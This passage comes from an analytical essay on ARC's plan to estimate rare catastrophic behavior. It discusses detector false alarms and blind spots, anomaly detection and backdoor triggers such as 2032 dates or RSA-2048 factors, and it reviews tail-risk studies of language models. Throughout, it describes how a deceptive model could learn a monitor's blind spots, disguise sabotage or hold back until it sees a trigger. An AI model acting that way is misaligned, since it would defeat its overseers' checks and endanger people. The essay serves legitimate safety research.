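| Misses nearly everything | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Also raises more false alarms | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 1.001 × 10⁻¹² | 1.000 × 10⁻¹² |
| Blind to what M does | 0 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

If the detector catches only one catastrophe in a million, p is a million times too low for the deceptive assistant. It would be useless as a measurement of risk, but it is still about a thousand times higher for the deceptive assistant than for the benign one. ARC concludes that a low chance of detection is enough to tell the two kinds of model apart, as long as false alarms are rarer than 10⁻¹⁵, the rate at which C detects real catastrophes.

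The misses also make estimation harder. With a perfect detector, three billion random samples would have a 95% chance of revealing the deceptive assistant, but this detector would need three million billion for the same chance. A weak detector makes the estimates smaller, and an ARC researcher replying to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* named very small estimates getting "lost in the noise" as one of the most worrying objections to the whole plan.

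A false alarm rate of one in a trillion harmless outputs would hide the difference between the assistants, even though it would be extremely low for ordinary purposes. The two values of p differ by only 0.1%, while current estimators can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. The false alarm rate would also vary between models, since they suggest different harmless actions. If the benign assistant's rate were 2 × 10⁻¹², that assistant would look twice as dangerous as the deceptive one.

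ARC has reason to expect false alarms because some harmless actions may confuse the weaker model, just as people can often alter an image so that an image classifier gives a completely wrong answer. Some inputs would lead even a benign M to suggest such actions.

The blind spot is the most dangerous error. Suppose C can't recognize designs that fail only after 40 years, and M can predict this. M can then limit itself to such designs, and p will be the same as for the benign assistant. Even if M suggested such a design on every input, C would never flag one and p would be zero.

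The estimate depends on how well M knows C's blind spot. If M misjudged the blind spot in one catastrophe out of a thousand, and C always caught those, p would be 10⁻¹², a million times the benign assistant's value. A deceptive model's uncertainty about the detector therefore protects the developers, as long as training doesn't remove that uncertainty.

### Measuring the detector's errors

Developers can't confirm error rates this low by testing C in the usual way. If C raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless outputs, the test shows only that f is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. To show that f is below 10⁻¹⁵, developers would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ harmless outputs and would have to be sure that every one was harmless.

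The fraction d is hard to measure for a different reason. A test needs examples of catastrophic suggestions, and the examples that matter come from a model smarter than C that is trying to get past it. Developers could write dangerous designs themselves or have the weaker model write some, but these are probably the easiest for C to recognize. A good result on them would be little evidence that C can recognize the others.

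If developers could generate outputs that were harmless by construction, a working estimator would let them estimate C's false alarm rate without drawing 10¹⁵ samples. They couldn't estimate d this way, because that would require a distribution over catastrophes that C doesn't recognize.

### Training M also trains it against C

Even with a perfect estimator, training M to lower p can make M's catastrophes harder to detect instead of less likely. Suppose false alarms are negligible, so p is about dh, and training reduces p from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁸. h may have fallen from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², making M a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe. Or h may be unchanged, and C may be a thousand times less likely to recognize the catastrophes M causes. Both changes lower p by the same amount, so training rewards them equally.

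Taking derivatives through the composed network makes this worse. The derivatives show how to change M's output so that C is less likely to flag it, and either a safer design or a better-disguised one can achieve that. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman treats a model more capable than its detector as a separate problem from the slowness of sampling. He believes ARC's agenda can address both problems, but the post mostly leaves out the first.

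The reader who questioned Xu about monitoring raised the same difficulty. If training M against a monitor fails because M learns to fool it, training M against an estimate based on that monitor should fail too. Xu agreed that the detector, C, has to be reasonably robust. He thought it would be enough for C to have at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe.

The words "any particular" are essential to this answer. If every catastrophe M could produce has at least that chance of detection, then p is at least 10⁻⁶ × h, and therefore

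h ≤ 10⁶ × p.

Developers who reduced p to 10⁻²⁴ would then know that h was at most 10⁻¹⁸, no matter how M had changed during training. An average detection rate does not guarantee this. Suppose C catches 99.9% of the catastrophes M currently produces but never catches the rest. M could learn to produce only the kind that C misses, and p would fall to zero while h stayed the same.

A fixed detector always gives the same verdict on the same input and output, so a one-in-a-million chance of detecting each catastrophe has to come from randomness in C's investigation. For example, C might pick one of a design's million components at random and test it exhaustively. If every catastrophic design has at least one component that would reveal the danger when tested, C has at least a one-in-a-million chance of detecting each such design, and M can't predict which component C will pick. If C always tested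 the same component, M could learn to produce catastrophic designs in which that component passes the test. The random choice can count as part of the input x, like the random choices a chatbot makes.

This example assumes that C can recognize the bad component when testing it. If the weaker model couldn't recognize a catastrophe under any test, choosing tests at random doesn't help. Xu's condition is therefore much weaker than ordinary reliability, but it still requires C to have no blind spots, and nobody has shown how to establish that.

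### Checking outputs in use

If C is good enough to train against, developers might also use it to filter every output after release. Matolcsi points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that this would solve the whole problem if C were reliable and as fast as M. ARC therefore usually assumes that C is reliable but too slow to run on every output.

Filtering and estimating risk before release need different kinds of accuracy, as well as different speeds. Suppose an assistant handles a billion requests a day and causes a catastrophe on one in a billion, or about one a day. A filter that caught one catastrophe in a million would stop one about every 2,700 years. The same detector could still reveal the danger before release if its false alarms were rare enough and the estimator worked.

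By contrast, a detector that catches 99% of catastrophes and raises one false alarm per million harmless outputs would work well as a filter. It would stop nearly all the catastrophes, and staff could review the thousand false alarms it raised each day. But it would be nearly useless for estimating the probability of catastrophe, because p would be about 10⁻⁶ whether the model was deceptive or benign.

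Xu objected that developers who rely on monitoring may have no safe fallback action when the filter rejects an output. He granted that monitoring lets them keep training M whenever they catch it attempting a catastrophe, but without a fallback they may not have time.

This argument is strong for a flight controller in the middle of a landing but weaker for the engineering assistant, whose suggestions can usually wait a day for review. Filtering also works on the inputs people actually send, so it doesn't depend on a good choice of D. Where a safe fallback exists, developers have good reason to do both.

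Developers also have to run the filter, and somebody has to respond to its alarms. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* complained in 2026 that developers supervised their frontier models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking outside companies. This complaint is more about how developers used monitoring than about how accurate detectors are, but it makes a check before release more attractive.

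### Outputs chosen to look benign

ARC plans to make an imperfect detector more robust through mechanistic anomaly detection. An action can look benign because it is benign or because M selected it to look that way. ARC thinks it should be possible to distinguish these cases by examining how the network arrived at its output. C would then not have to recognize a disguised action as harmful, because the process that produced it would look unusual.

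Matolcsi describes the original version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), using the AI system that guards a diamond:

1. Developers collect a large and varied set of cases in which the cameras show the diamond in its vault and nobody has tampered with them.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, in mathematical form, of why the system's actions lead to those pictures. In all these cases the explanation depends on the diamond really being there.
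3. In use, another algorithm compares the system's activations with the explanation. If the cameras show the diamond because the system has tampered with them, the usual explanation no longer fits, and the algorithm raises an alarm.

To avoid the question of what counts as unusual, ARC often studies a simpler problem called safe distillation, where an anomaly is a disagreement between two models. Developers train a faster, smarter model to give the same answers as a slow model they trust. They then want to detect when the fast model deliberately gives a different answer, without running the slow one.

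Matolcsi doubts that having the slow model helps much. The plan, as he understood it, was to match parts of the fast model's reasoning with parts of the slow model's. He gives the example of a strong chess network and the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by checking every possible continuation and would take impossibly long. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of that search. Matching ARC's weaker model to M would be similarly difficult if the weaker model reasoned at length in text while M answered in a single pass.

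False alarms are the main difficulty in the general problem, which has no slow model to define the right answer. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which the system defeats with nanobots of its own. The diamond is safe and nobody has deceived anyone, but no case in the original set looked like this. He doubts that an algorithm could treat tampering as unusual and this defense as normal. His colleagues agreed that outlandish events would cause false alarms, but he expected false alarms far more often than they did, perhaps whenever a robber used a new type of drill.

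False alarms from an anomaly detector would seriously weaken an estimate of p. Suppose one request in a million is new enough to set off the anomaly detector. Even if the anomaly detector caught every disguised catastrophe, it would raise a thousand false alarms for each real one on a deceptive model with h = 10⁻⁹. Anomaly detection could therefore remove the detector's blind spots and still leave the estimate unable to distinguish the two kinds of model. It would be more likely to help as a filter during use, with people reviewing the alarms.

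ARC's proposed way to separate tampering from harmless novelty relies on tampering being fragile. If the system protects the diamond honestly, deleting half of its actions may make the diamond disappear, but all the cameras will still agree. If the system faked the pictures, deleting half of its actions might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. A predictor that can forecast what the cameras would show after each deletion could reveal the deception.

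Matolcsi calls the idea clever but finds several gaps. Twenty actions have about a million subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰, although he expects an efficient search could handle this. A system that hires people to do the tampering takes only one action, and deleting it doesn't produce inconsistent pictures. If the robber is tampering too, an honest system that defends every camera will look guilty, because deleting half its defenses leaves half the cameras showing false pictures. ARC had no solution for this last case.

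A model that suddenly turns on its developers might not look anomalous. According to Matolcsi, a scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and it eventually betrays its developers for the same reason. An algorithm that looks for unusual reasons for the model's behavior could find none. The training cases may also include small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, which the algorithm would then treat as normal.

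### Progress on anomaly detection

In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed three challenges in its plan. One was checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happens "because of" a given explanation, which is the central step in anomaly detection. ARC had some intuition for why this should be possible and expected significant progress within six months. It saw finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

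According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by 2025 ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem and no idea what one would look like. The researcher who worried that estimates would be lost in noise also named false alarms in anomaly detection as a leading objection. In 2026, an ARC researcher giving a personal view of the agenda listed anomaly detection as "optional" and wrote that it was mostly on the back burner. This researcher still thought it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but said nobody had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

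Simpler versions of the detector exist. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) used the internal features of language models made to behave oddly to train detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from those in the training environment. They tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston et al. conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

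These results are some evidence that a network's internals contain useful signs of unusual behavior. They fall far short of what ARC needs, because a catastrophe detector has to work on the one model developers plan to release, including on behavior that nobody planted in it. Separating two groups of test cases also doesn't show that false alarms are as rare as one in a trillion.

### Asking what an investigation would find

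In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described another way to define the catastrophe. Developers could use the estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimator wouldn't need any concept of a takeover attempt, because an attempt by M would raise this probability anyway.

This definition replaces the weaker model's immediate verdict with what people would find later, with more time and evidence. It can also miss a catastrophe, because M could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". To cover the remaining cases, the definition would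 have to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations themselves, which brings back the problem that anomaly detection was meant to solve.

### Why ARC works on the estimator first

ARC said in 2024 that it hadn't prioritized research on better detectors. It thought it was more likely to fail at estimating p than at defining a catastrophe whose probability would be worth estimating. The definition wouldn't have to cover every catastrophe. For instance, C could be a simple program that checks whether M has tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer. The program would miss most kinds of harm, but it would rarely be wrong about this one, and a low estimate of its probability would still be useful.

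The order of work also makes sense because anomaly detection and the kind of estimator ARC now wants both need explanations of how a network produces its outputs. If ARC can't find such explanations, its plans for C and for the estimator both fail. Finding them will give ARC a better starting point for the detector than it has now.

However, ARC gave no evidence for its view of which problem is harder, and its progress since then doesn't settle the question. Theorems and experiments now support the estimator, at least for random networks, but the detector has had little attention. In 2026 the same ARC researcher described deciding what behavior to reward as the most neglected part of the agenda. The researcher expected that ARC's tools, if they worked at all, could train a model toward a suitable target, but that nobody at ARC would be able to test this for years. The target can be slow and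 impractical, as long as it is a well-defined function that scores outputs and distinguishes making the world good from making the user think the world is good. A detector can't make that distinction if M is able to fool it.

The two problems are also less separate than ARC's order of work suggests. A detector that catches only one catastrophe in a million requires an estimator that works at probabilities a million times smaller than if it caught them all. A detector that runs experiments and reasons at length may be impossible to analyze with methods designed for a single pass through a network. An estimator tested only on thresholds and single tokens could pass those tests and still not work with any detector worth trusting. Early work on realistic detectors, even poor ones, would show how small the probabilities are likely to be and what kind of computation the estimator has to handle.

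## Which inputs the probability refers to

The model that checks whether the year is 2032 has no single probability of catastrophe, because p is practically zero on documents from today and close to one on documents from 2032. As long as C fires on some inputs and not on others, p can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on the choice of D. A developer who reports that p is 10⁻¹² therefore tells people very little unless the developer also states D.

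Nobody knows exactly which inputs a model will receive in use, so developers have to estimate p for a distribution they can specify and then work out what the estimate implies for the inputs people will send.

### From the estimate to the risk in use

Let U(x) be the probability of input x in use. Suppose no input is more than r times as likely in use as under D, so U(x) ≤ r × D(x) for every x. Adding up both sides over the inputs on which C fires gives

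probability that C fires in use ≤ r × p.

The bound also follows from the importance sampling formula that Wu and Hilton use. Reweighting from D to U multiplies each input's contribution by U(x)/D(x), which is at most r.

If r is 1,000 and p is 10⁻¹⁵, the detector fires in use on at most one request in 10¹². An assistant that handles a billion requests a day would then trigger it at most about once every 1,000 days. Using the bound doesn't require knowing which inputs are dangerous, because it allows for the worst case, in which every dangerous input is r times as likely in use. However, any error in the estimate of p carries over to the bound, so if the estimate is too low by a factor of 400, the bound is too.

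For text, r can easily be enormous. Suppose each token can be up to 10% more likely in use than under D, given the tokens before it. Then r could be as high as 1.1²⁰, or about 7, for a 20-token prompt and 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, for a 1,000-token prompt.

If the inputs that break the condition make up a fraction δ of use, the risk is at most rp + δ, so the bound can't fall below δ however small p is. For example, if one request in 10,000 comes from attackers whose prompts D hardly covers, the bound is at least 10⁻⁴.

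The bound fails if D gives zero probability to an input that people might send, because no finite r satisfies the condition for that input. The estimate could then be zero, and correct under D, even for a model that is certain to cause a catastrophe on its first day of use.

Developers can avoid some of these zeros by mixing distributions. If D draws one input in a hundred from a second distribution V, no input is more than 100 times as likely under V as under D. An estimate for D then also bounds the risk under V, with r = 100. Mixing has little downside, but it only covers alternatives that somebody has thought of and can specify.

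### Candidates for D

The training distribution is the obvious choice because developers already have it and it resembles much of ordinary use. But a stored set of training examples, like the earlier list of known project descriptions, gives zero probability to everything else. Recent user requests are more realistic than training data but have the same limitation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that beta test data can correct for some differences between testing and use. However, this data can't correct for changes over time.

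The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs, which gives some probability to inputs near the ones on the list. How much probability they get depends on the kind of noise. Suppose the noise replaces each token of a 200-token document with probability 1%, choosing the new token at random from a vocabulary of 48,262. The chance of producing one particular document that differs from the original in three tokens is about 10⁻²¹. For ten tokens, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸. This noise mostly produces misprints, and it would almost never turn an article from today into a convincing one from 2032.

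Hilton proposes a more selective kind of noise for the 2032 model. The model might notice that a fake article names the wrong president, so the testers randomize the name and any other details they don't know how to fill in. With ten blanks and 1,000 options for each, a document with all the right answers has probability 10⁻³⁰. That is still far too small to estimate by sampling, but it is much larger than 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ for the same number of changes. The options must include the right answers. One questioner at his talk doubted that testers would think of the right things to vary, and compared the problem to predicting that humans would like ice cream.

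The widest choice makes all inputs equally likely. ARC notes that this uniform distribution is guaranteed to include any catastrophic inputs that exist. For prompts of 20 tokens from the same vocabulary, the probability of any one prompt is

(1/48,262)²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴.

If exactly one prompt triggers a catastrophe, an estimator has to distinguish a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero. The smallest probability in the language model benchmark is 10⁻⁹, which is 85 orders of magnitude larger. If people send the triggering prompt once in a million requests, r is about 5 × 10⁸⁷, so the bound guarantees a risk under one in a billion only if p is below about 10⁻⁹⁷.

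The detector, C, would need a similarly extreme false-alarm rate. Almost all the prompts are gibberish. If about 30 tokens make sense at each position, only one prompt in 10⁶⁴ is readable, so nearly all the replies C classified would be M's responses to nonsense. Even with only one false alarm in 10¹⁵ harmless replies, false alarms would outnumber the real catastrophe by about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to one. ARC concedes that the catastrophic inputs in a uniform distribution may be highly unrealistic, but thinks that making M safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice.

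The most promising candidate is a red team, treated as a random process instead of a collection of finished attacks. ARC observes that any strategy for producing test inputs, such as having an AI system modify training examples, defines a distribution over inputs because it turns random noise into inputs. Developers can then ask how likely the red team is to succeed, even if it never has. Suppose the red team is a language model that writes 20-token prompts and gives each token of the dangerous prompt a probability of about 1/30. It would write that prompt with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, which is about 10⁶⁴ times the probability under the uniform distribution. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary also gives every prompt a nonzero probability, although its developers can introduce zeros by excluding unlikely tokens from sampling.

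This D still depends on what the red team knows. A red-team model with no information about 2032 would write a convincing article from that year only by luck. A questioner asked Hilton why the probability on an ordinary distribution should have any bearing on an adversarial one. Hilton answered that all adversarial training has this problem, since somebody has to come up with plausible situations, and that low probability estimation generalizes the idea. He wasn't sure that this was a very good answer. The comparison with adversarial training is fair, because a distribution that contains a trigger is easier to find than the trigger itself. But the answer doesn't give developers a way to tell whether they have found such a distribution.

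### Triggers that testers can't construct

None of these choices will detect every deceptively aligned model. As ARC acknowledges, a model may behave catastrophically only on an input that the red team doesn't know about or can't produce.

For the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, the trigger had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ when random numbers replaced the factors. If somebody publishes the factors and one request in a thousand then includes them, the ratio r is 10³⁰⁵, and the bound on the risk is 10³⁰⁵ × 10⁻³⁰⁸ = 10⁻³, which is exactly right. To use this bound, however, developers would need an estimator that can tell 10⁻³⁰⁸ from zero and a detector with practically no false alarms.

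Hilton suggests that developers could sometimes describe D without being able to draw from it. If they worry about a trigger based on a hash function, they could define D as the inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. Nobody can produce such an input, but an estimator might still be able to estimate M's behavior on one. Similarly, developers could define D as requests that contain two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. The estimator would then assume that the multiplication check passes and estimate what M does next, without using either factor.

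No one has demonstrated an estimator that accepts this kind of description, but one would solve part of the problem. Using one would require the developers to know which puzzle triggers the catastrophic behavior. ARC also mentions triggers based on an obscure theory of how society will develop, which the developers might not recognize as a puzzle.

Evidence that the year is 2032 is harder to describe than a solution to a puzzle. A short program can check the factors of RSA-2048, but no short program can check that an article comes from 2032. Randomizing the details works only if few details matter and they don't depend on each other. In real documents, the president's name has to agree with the party in power, the names of ministers and the laws they passed. Each additional detail the model checks makes a randomly completed document less likely to pass.

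For these cases, ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model contains information that it will meet a catastrophic input, the estimate should include that information. Suppose M's weights encode a 30% probability that somebody will factor RSA-2048 by 2040. The estimator would use 30% for the chance that the opportunity arises, instead of the 10⁻³⁰⁸ it gets from random numbers. The developers wouldn't need to factor the number or make their own forecast.

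The hope is unfulfilled because getting such a forecast out of a model is a case of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem ARC hasn't solved. An algorithm would have to find the 30% in the weights and determine that it refers to M's own future inputs, not to a character in a story or somebody else's opinion.

The hope also applies only to triggers that the model forecasts. A model could attack whenever it sees the factors of RSA-2048 without predicting whether it will ever see them. There would then be no forecast to extract, so the estimator couldn't give the probability of a catastrophe while the model is in use.

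### Distributions known only through examples

Estimators need different information about D. Random sampling needs only inputs drawn from D. Importance sampling also has to calculate D(x) for each input it tries. Cumulant propagation needs a closed-form formula for D. Wu and colleagues list board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where such a formula might exist. They name input distributions known only through samples as a key challenge for future work.

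The candidates differ in which of these they allow:

| Input distribution | Can developers draw inputs? | Can they calculate D(x)? | Is there a closed form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored user requests | Yes | Yes, but it is zero for any new request | No useful one |
| Independent random tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts written by a language model | Yes | Yes, in one run of that model | Only if the estimator also analyzes that model |
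| Attacks written by people | Yes, slowly | No | No |
| Inputs whose hash is a string of zeros | No | Only up to an unknown constant | Yes, as a condition |

An analyst could calculate the cumulants from stored examples and start the propagation from those. Wu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who did something similar to train small networks on standard tests such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This may be good enough for average behavior, but for rare events it has the same weakness as sampling.

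The estimator could get around this by treating a language model that writes prompts as the first part of the composed network. The prompt generator, M and C would then together turn random bits, whose distribution has a very simple closed form, into a 0 or a 1. But generating a 200-token prompt would add 200 runs of a trained network before M starts, and current analytic methods can't handle even one run of a trained language model.

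### Chance over inputs and chance over outputs

Most work on larger language models avoids this difficulty by sampling and extrapolating instead. It also studies a different source of chance. Because chatbots add randomness as they write, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If q(x) is the chance that prompt x leads to a harmful answer, then

p = the average of q(x), with x drawn from D.

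In their tests, Wu and Hilton always take the highest-scoring token, so each input gives only one output. This makes q(x) either 0 or 1, and p is the probability of drawing a triggering input. Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate only q(x).

Treating the model's random choices as part of the input gives the same p, but it hides a practical difference. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, and another gives a harmful answer to every prompt with probability one in a million. Both have p = 10⁻⁶. Repeating a single prompt a few million times would expose the second model but would almost certainly find nothing wrong with the first. An attacker who finds a bad prompt can make the first model fail every time, but would need about a million attempts for each failure of the second.

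The simplest way to study chance over outputs is with an event that needs no judge. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took a small model that writes children's stories, fixed the opening words and estimated how often the 100-token continuation is unusually hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

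Text with 4 characters per word and 10 words per sentence scores about 2.4, which is about right for a young child. Text with 5 characters per word and 20 words per sentence scores about 12. The team repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favored extreme scores. They then reweighted the results to correct for this preference. Because a formula defines the event, there are no misses or false alarms, but a story too difficult for children is a very mild stand-in for harm.

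### Forecasts from a sample of queries

Jones and colleagues treat both inputs and outputs as random. They draw a small set of queries from a distribution, measure the probability q(x) that the model answers each one harmfully, and forecast the largest q(x) in a much larger set from the same distribution. Because q(x) can be small without being zero, a query can be informative even if the model has never answered it harmfully.

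The method uses the ten largest values of q in the sample. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log₁₀ q for the worst query tends to shrink by the same factor. For example, suppose the top 1% of 1,000 queries have q of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single worst has q = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ q has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have −log₁₀ q of about 2.7, or q ≈ 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 should have q ≈ 0.02. The justification for this extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

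To test for misuse, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had not trained to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

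The paper also forecasts the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This can be high even if the probability of a harmful answer to each query, q, is low. If q is 10⁻⁵ for each of 500,000 queries, the aggregate risk is 99%. Forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were wrong by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20.

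Most of these results depend on a narrow definition of harm. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of one keyword within it. Both measures miss every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with 10,000 queries per substance, they sampled 100 or more answers to each query and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This is closer to real misuse, but it would also count warnings that mention the keyword. For misaligned actions, they gave a model 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and measured how often it chose the power-seeking or self-preserving option in two-choice questions. This test needs no judge, but a model's choice may differ from what it would do in practice.

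The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues don't study distribution shift, which they say could happen if attackers adapt or people use models in new ways. Even without a shift, the forecast only extrapolates a trend visible in the sample. Suppose one query in ten million contains a trigger that always works, and on all other queries q is tiny and unrelated to the trigger. The ten worst of 1,000 queries would give no evidence of the trigger. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to billions of queries, but their tests cover at most about three orders of magnitude.

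### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* starts with q(x) for individual prompts. Angell and colleagues gave five language models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. A judge model trained for that benchmark scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

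To estimate q(x) with fewer samples, the team made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. The unsafe version usually writes only the first few tokens, and the original model completes the answer. Suppose the unsafe version begins with "Sure" half the time, the original does so once in 1,000 answers, and half the answers that begin this way are harmful. A quarter of the samples are then harmful, each with weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which gives q = 5 × 10⁻⁴. This estimate is correct if harmful answers never begin any other way.

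When part of each token's probability comes from the original model, the unsafe version can produce every answer the original might give, just as mixing distributions removes zeros from D. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Importance sampling also did better in tests on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge.

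The same study shows that q(x) for one prompt is a poor guide to q(x) for other prompts. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated q of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ on Phi-4, and a rewording with almost the same meaning had 0.19, about 200,000 times as high. This pair is extreme because it uses the worst of the 25 rewordings. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the most dangerous rewordings quickly lead to harmful answers. It can't confirm the lowest estimates, some of which are around 10⁻¹², and importance sampling tends to underestimate q when it misses some kinds of harmful answer. The true differences may therefore be smaller, but they are still too large to treat one wording as representative.

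The team then returned to a distribution over prompts. If F is the share of prompts with q below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. But a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so this test involved almost no distribution shift. They say a model of how ordinary users write safe prompts would be an extremely valuable extension. It would supply the D that the experiment lacks.

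### Interpolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also used a less safe version of the model, but extrapolated from it instead of reweighting its answers. They combined Qwen 3 4B with a modified copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. At each step, they averaged the two models' token scores, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the copy. They measured how often the combined model complied with a harmful request at several values of α, and found that once this rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α increased.

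Suppose the combined model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7. Continuing the line to α = 1 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the rate at 0.7 were 0.5% instead, the estimate would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times lower. The method therefore works only if the measurements are precise and the line is straight. The authors warn that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

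The test of the method used 200 standard harmful requests, with 100,000 responses to each as ground truth. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the model had complied. The task was to identify which of the requests that the original model refused 100 times in a row it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The new method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling.

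That score only measures whether the method ranks the requests correctly. An estimator that was a thousand times too low on every request would get the same score, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. The importance sampling baseline also drew its answers directly from the modified copy, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to bring their unsafe version closer to the original.

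The studies differ in what they leave to chance and in what they count as the event:

| Study | Prompts | Answers | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random tokens | Fixed by the prompt | The model outputs one chosen token |
| Jones and colleagues | Random queries or system prompts | Random | A set sentence, a keyword or a quiz answer |
| Dorman and colleagues | Fixed | Random | An extreme readability score |
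| Angell and colleagues | Fixed, then random rewordings | Random | A judge model's score passes a threshold |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Fixed | Random | A judge model decides that the model complied |

Pernice and Aranguri propose extending their method to any test with a pass or fail result, including a red-teaming process that writes its own prompts. They would run the process on the combined model and extrapolate the failure rate to the original. D would then be the distribution of prompts the red team produces, and the estimate would account for randomness in both the prompts and the answers. They haven't tested this. The method would also need a version of the model that fails often. Weakening refusals might not produce such a version of the 2032 model, because that model holds back only until it sees evidence that the red team can't write.
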